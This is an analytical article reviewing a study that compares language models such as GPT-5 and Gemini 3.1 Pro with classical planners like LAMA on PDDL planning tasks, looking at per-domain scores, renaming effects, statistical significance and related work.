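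LAMA had one processor core, 8 GiB of memory and 30 minutes for each task, and it stopped at the first plan it found. GPT-5 always answered within 30 minutes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro within 10.

The researchers then repeated the test with random strings in place of all the names. The two versions of the paper give these totals out of 360:

| System | Plain names | Random names | Share of successes lost |
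|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Best of the three planners | 234 | 234 | none |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | none |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | 6% |

OpenAI's models improved quickly, from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which solved none of the plain tasks, to GPT-5, which solved 205. The large gain from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 took only four months, which fits the researchers' view that it came from special training in reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo may still have had some planning ability, because these tasks are mostly far larger than the three-to-five-block problems on which older models had some success.

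### Where the models win

The first version of the paper gives the scores for each domain, out of 45:

| Domain | What the plan must do | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, some for children with allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
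| Floortile | Paint a floor pattern with robots | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors by elevator | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 |

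GPT-5 matched LAMA overall only because of two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 83 of the 90 tasks and LAMA solved 33. In the other six domains, LAMA solved 171 tasks and GPT-5 solved 122, and GPT-5 didn't beat LAMA in any of them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro shows a milder form of the same pattern. It beat the best planner in four domains and lost in the other four. In Childsnack and Spanner, it solved 89 tasks to the planner's 53, but in the other six domains it solved 156 to the planner's 181.

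Spanner is an awkward domain for many planners, probably because of how they estimate the distance to the goal. A common method is to solve a simplified problem in which anything that becomes true stays true. A used spanner therefore still works, so one seems to be enough for every nut. A planner guided by this estimate has no reason to pick up more spanners before it walks to the gate, and it can't go back for them. A language model that finds the rule of taking every spanner avoids this problem. The corresponding rule in Childsnack is to use the safe ingredients for the children with allergies first.

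Finding these recipes is a real success, and ranking Gemini without its two best domains would be unfair. But if two of the eight domains can reverse the ranking, the totals reflect the choice of domains as much as the quality of the solvers.

The planners also have different strengths. Running all three on every task would have solved at least 253 tasks (the sum of the highest planner score in each domain), eight more than Gemini 3.1 Pro solved.

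GPT-5's failures on ten Miconic tasks show a different limitation. The tasks can be solved by simply fetching each passenger in turn and taking them to their floor, so GPT-5 is very unlikely to have failed for lack of a strategy. A more likely cause is an error somewhere in a very long plan. A model whose errors are independent must get 99.86% of its actions right to have an even chance of producing a valid 500-action plan. The models produced several valid plans of more than 500 steps. This remarkable accuracy is another reason to think that the 30-move limit in SokoBench came from counting identical squares, which a PDDL file doesn't require.

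### Is Gemini's lead real?

An 11-task lead is about 3 percentage points. If the two sets of results were independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly −4 to +10 points.

Gemini and the planner tried the same tasks, however, so a paired comparison would be better. That requires the outcome of every task, which Corrêa and colleagues promise to release once their paper is accepted. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had such data and reported that GPT-4o, when reasoning step by step, solved nine tasks it had otherwise failed and failed only one it had otherwise solved (p = 0.02 before correction for multiple comparisons).

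The domain totals are enough to show that Gemini's lead over the planner would not be statistically significant in a paired test of the task-level data. Gemini solved 36 more tasks than the planner in Childsnack and Spanner, so there must be at least 36 tasks that only Gemini solved. In the other six domains, there must be at least 25 that only the planner solved. If no other tasks were solved by just one of them, the test would compare 36 with 25 and give a p-value of about 0.2, with an interval for the lead from about −1 to +7 points. Any more such tasks would weaken the evidence.

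Gemini would probably still lead if it tried the same 360 tasks again. If 60 of the tasks were toss-ups for Gemini and its results on the rest never changed, its total would vary with a standard deviation of about four tasks, much less than 11. The lead may well be stable on these tasks and still be weak evidence about performance on others.

We can infer even less about other domains from these results, because Gemini won in four domains and lost in four. The word "rival" in the paper's title describes the results fairly, but "surpass" would have overstated them.

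### What random names changed

With random names, the best planner solved 234 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231. Renaming lowered Gemini's score far less than it had lowered GPT-4's, which fell from a third of small Blocksworld problems to almost none. Gemini solved 14 fewer tasks with random names, a difference that could be due to chance if the two sets of results are treated as independent. GPT-5 solved 53 fewer, which is too many to attribute to chance, so it still relied on familiar words to some extent.

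Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only nine fewer tasks overall, because it solved 23 more in four domains and 32 fewer in the other four. It fell from 23 to 9 in Miconic and rose from 30 to 39 in Spanner. The newer models also improved in some domains. Gemini 3 Pro went from 35 to 39 in Blocksworld, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 30 to 34 in Transport.

Random names shouldn't make a task easier, so the gains with them may be luck. A rise from 30 to 34 out of 45 could easily happen by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise in Spanner would be surprising on its own (p-value of about 0.02), but it is less surprising as one of the dozens of comparisons in the study.

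Another possible explanation for the gains is that random names made Gemini 2.5 Pro work more carefully, which could help in domains where it otherwise makes careless mistakes. It used many more reasoning tokens on the tasks it solved with random names than on those it solved with plain names. Running each task several times, with the same token budget for both versions, would show whether the gains are real.

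Gemini 3.1 Pro also recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names. If it solved those tasks by recalling a strategy for the familiar domain, its scores should have held up better there than in the other four.

| Domains | Plain names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that Gemini recognised | 104 | 97 | −7 |
| Four that it did not | 141 | 134 | −7 |

The losses were the same. Gemini solved 134 of 180 tasks in domains it did not recognise, so most of its success can't have depended on recognition.

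The comparison is limited because the recognised domains were harder for Gemini to begin with and each group has only four domains. A model might also draw on a familiar strategy without identifying the domain in its answer. Still, there is no clear gap between the two groups, and one would be likely if recall were the main explanation.

### Gaps in the record

The study's main text says the models ran with default settings, but its appendix lists a temperature of 0.1 and a top-p of 0.5 for every model except GPT-5, which accepts only a temperature of 1. A top-p of 0.5 limits the model to the most probable tokens that together make up half of the probability. The appendix also says the researchers did not adjust top-p, though this may refer only to GPT-5.

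This confusion hardly weakens the main finding, since no sampling setting could make a model produce hundreds of valid plans if it lacked the ability. But anyone repeating the study has to guess the settings. The two newest Gemini models were also preview versions, which may not remain available.

Corrêa and colleagues used only one prompt wording, and its plain version names the domain, which gives the model an extra cue. The worked examples are also closer to some of the eight test domains than to others. Logistics, which appears in the examples, resembles Transport because both involve vehicles that deliver packages. That resemblance doesn't seem to have mattered much, since GPT-5 solved fewer tasks in Transport than in Spanner or Childsnack, and fewer Transport tasks than LAMA did.

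Giving each model only one attempt per task is harder to excuse. In the first study, GPT-5's 720 prompts cost about $100, and DeepSeek-R1's part cost about $9. Five attempts at every task would have cost around $500 for GPT-5 and $46 for DeepSeek-R1, and would have shown how consistent each model is.

The researchers also left the maximum answer length at each provider's default, so some failures on the largest tasks may have occurred because the answer was cut off.

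### What the study refutes

At least one language model can plan by itself on these tasks, which contradicts the claim that language models can't. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 231 valid plans for newly generated tasks in which every name was a random string. It had no tools and no worked example from the same domain, and a validator checked every action. Copying from the prompt, familiar wording, lenient grading and luck can't explain hundreds of long valid plans.

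It is less clear how much of this ability is search. In Spanner, Childsnack, Miconic and Blocksworld, a model can solve many problems by following a fixed procedure. Sokoban is a better test because one misplaced box can make a puzzle unsolvable. GPT-5 solved some Sokoban problems, even when the names in them were replaced with random ones, but the set includes puzzles with a single box, and the totals don't show how many boxes the solved puzzles had.

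All eight domains are also public, so every model may have been trained on their rules. The study is strong evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro can plan on new problems in these domains, even when the names are unfamiliar. It didn't test whether the model can plan in a newly invented domain.

### Models released since

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released Gemini 4, GPT-6 and Claude Fable. There appear to be no published results for any of them on comparable PDDL tasks. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of problems, such as GPT-6 Astra's results on the topological puzzles in *MindTopo*. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores are a poor basis for estimating theirs, because earlier gains came in jumps. A new test should use newly generated tasks, since the original 360 could enter training data once the researchers release them.

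Pessimistic results keep appearing, often from older or weaker models. In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues published a study of four models, none of which was a reasoning model. They chose these models because the prompting methods under test were designed for non-reasoning models, and they note that models trained to reason at length may behave differently. Their results are therefore compatible with Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

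*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), from the same month, reports a larger effect of renaming. The share of valid Blocksworld plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0% as the researchers renamed more of the predicates. The model never refused, so the whole loss came from malformed plans and forbidden actions. But answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, so the result is a poor guide to what a frontier model can do. The introduction also repeats an earlier finding that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard PDDL benchmarks. That figure was long out of date by October 2026, because GPT-5 had solved 57% of tasks much harder than those in most earlier tests.

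*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, 2026) reports results that seem to contradict the frontier study more directly. With a few exceptions, the models scored below 65% on its questions about parts of planning, and the paper concludes that they can't even identify which actions are possible in a given state. Two differences may explain how a model could still write a valid plan of 500 steps. *ACPBench Hard* mostly tested earlier models, and its question about possible actions requires a list of every permitted action, while a planner needs only one good action at a time. Similarly, someone can play a legal game of chess without being able to list every legal move in each position.

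An earlier comparison shows how much the models have improved and why fresh tasks matter. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 published competition problems from five domains. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning did best, solving 63.4%, while the planner Fast Downward solved all but two problems. Even models without special training in reasoning did well in the elevator domain, and the researchers suspected that its problems had been in the training data. They could not check this because the problems had been public since 2000. The models struggled in two domains with tighter constraints, in which a robot mixes drinks or tidies a house.

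### Where the sceptics stand now

Some critics have changed their position. In *Planning in the LLM Era* (May 2026), Katz and colleagues accept that GPT-5 can come close to LAMA's coverage on existing domains, but they note that the models perform worse when names change and use far more computing power.

The first reservation is based on the 2025 version of the frontier study, and it is much weaker for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The second still holds. DeepSeek-R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of graphics memory, while LAMA needs 8 GiB of ordinary memory. Katz and colleagues also object that solving each task from scratch is wasteful, because nothing the model computes for one task helps with the next. They favour having the model write a reusable solver.

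The researchers who ran the frontier study largely agree. They write in its first version that they don't mean to claim that language models can replace planners. One of them, Jendrik Seipp, gave a talk titled "LLMs don't even need to plan — they can build planners" in June 2026 at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026). His abstract reports that the latest models beat the strongest planners on several benchmark domains, but that using a model as the planner is "still rarely the best choice". The workshop's description calls planning "one of the last bastions that remain standing".

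Subbarao Kambhampati, the best-known sceptic, doesn't seem to have replied to the study directly. In July 2026 he gave an invited talk at a machine learning conference, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*. He also discusses when reasoning models work and when they fail in Audible's podcast *Reasoning Models and Planning*. Neither title shows whether he has retracted or still defends his 2024 position. Part of that position still holds, because a language model can't guarantee that its plan is valid or that it will find one if one exists. The frontier study itself relied on VAL to reject invalid plans.
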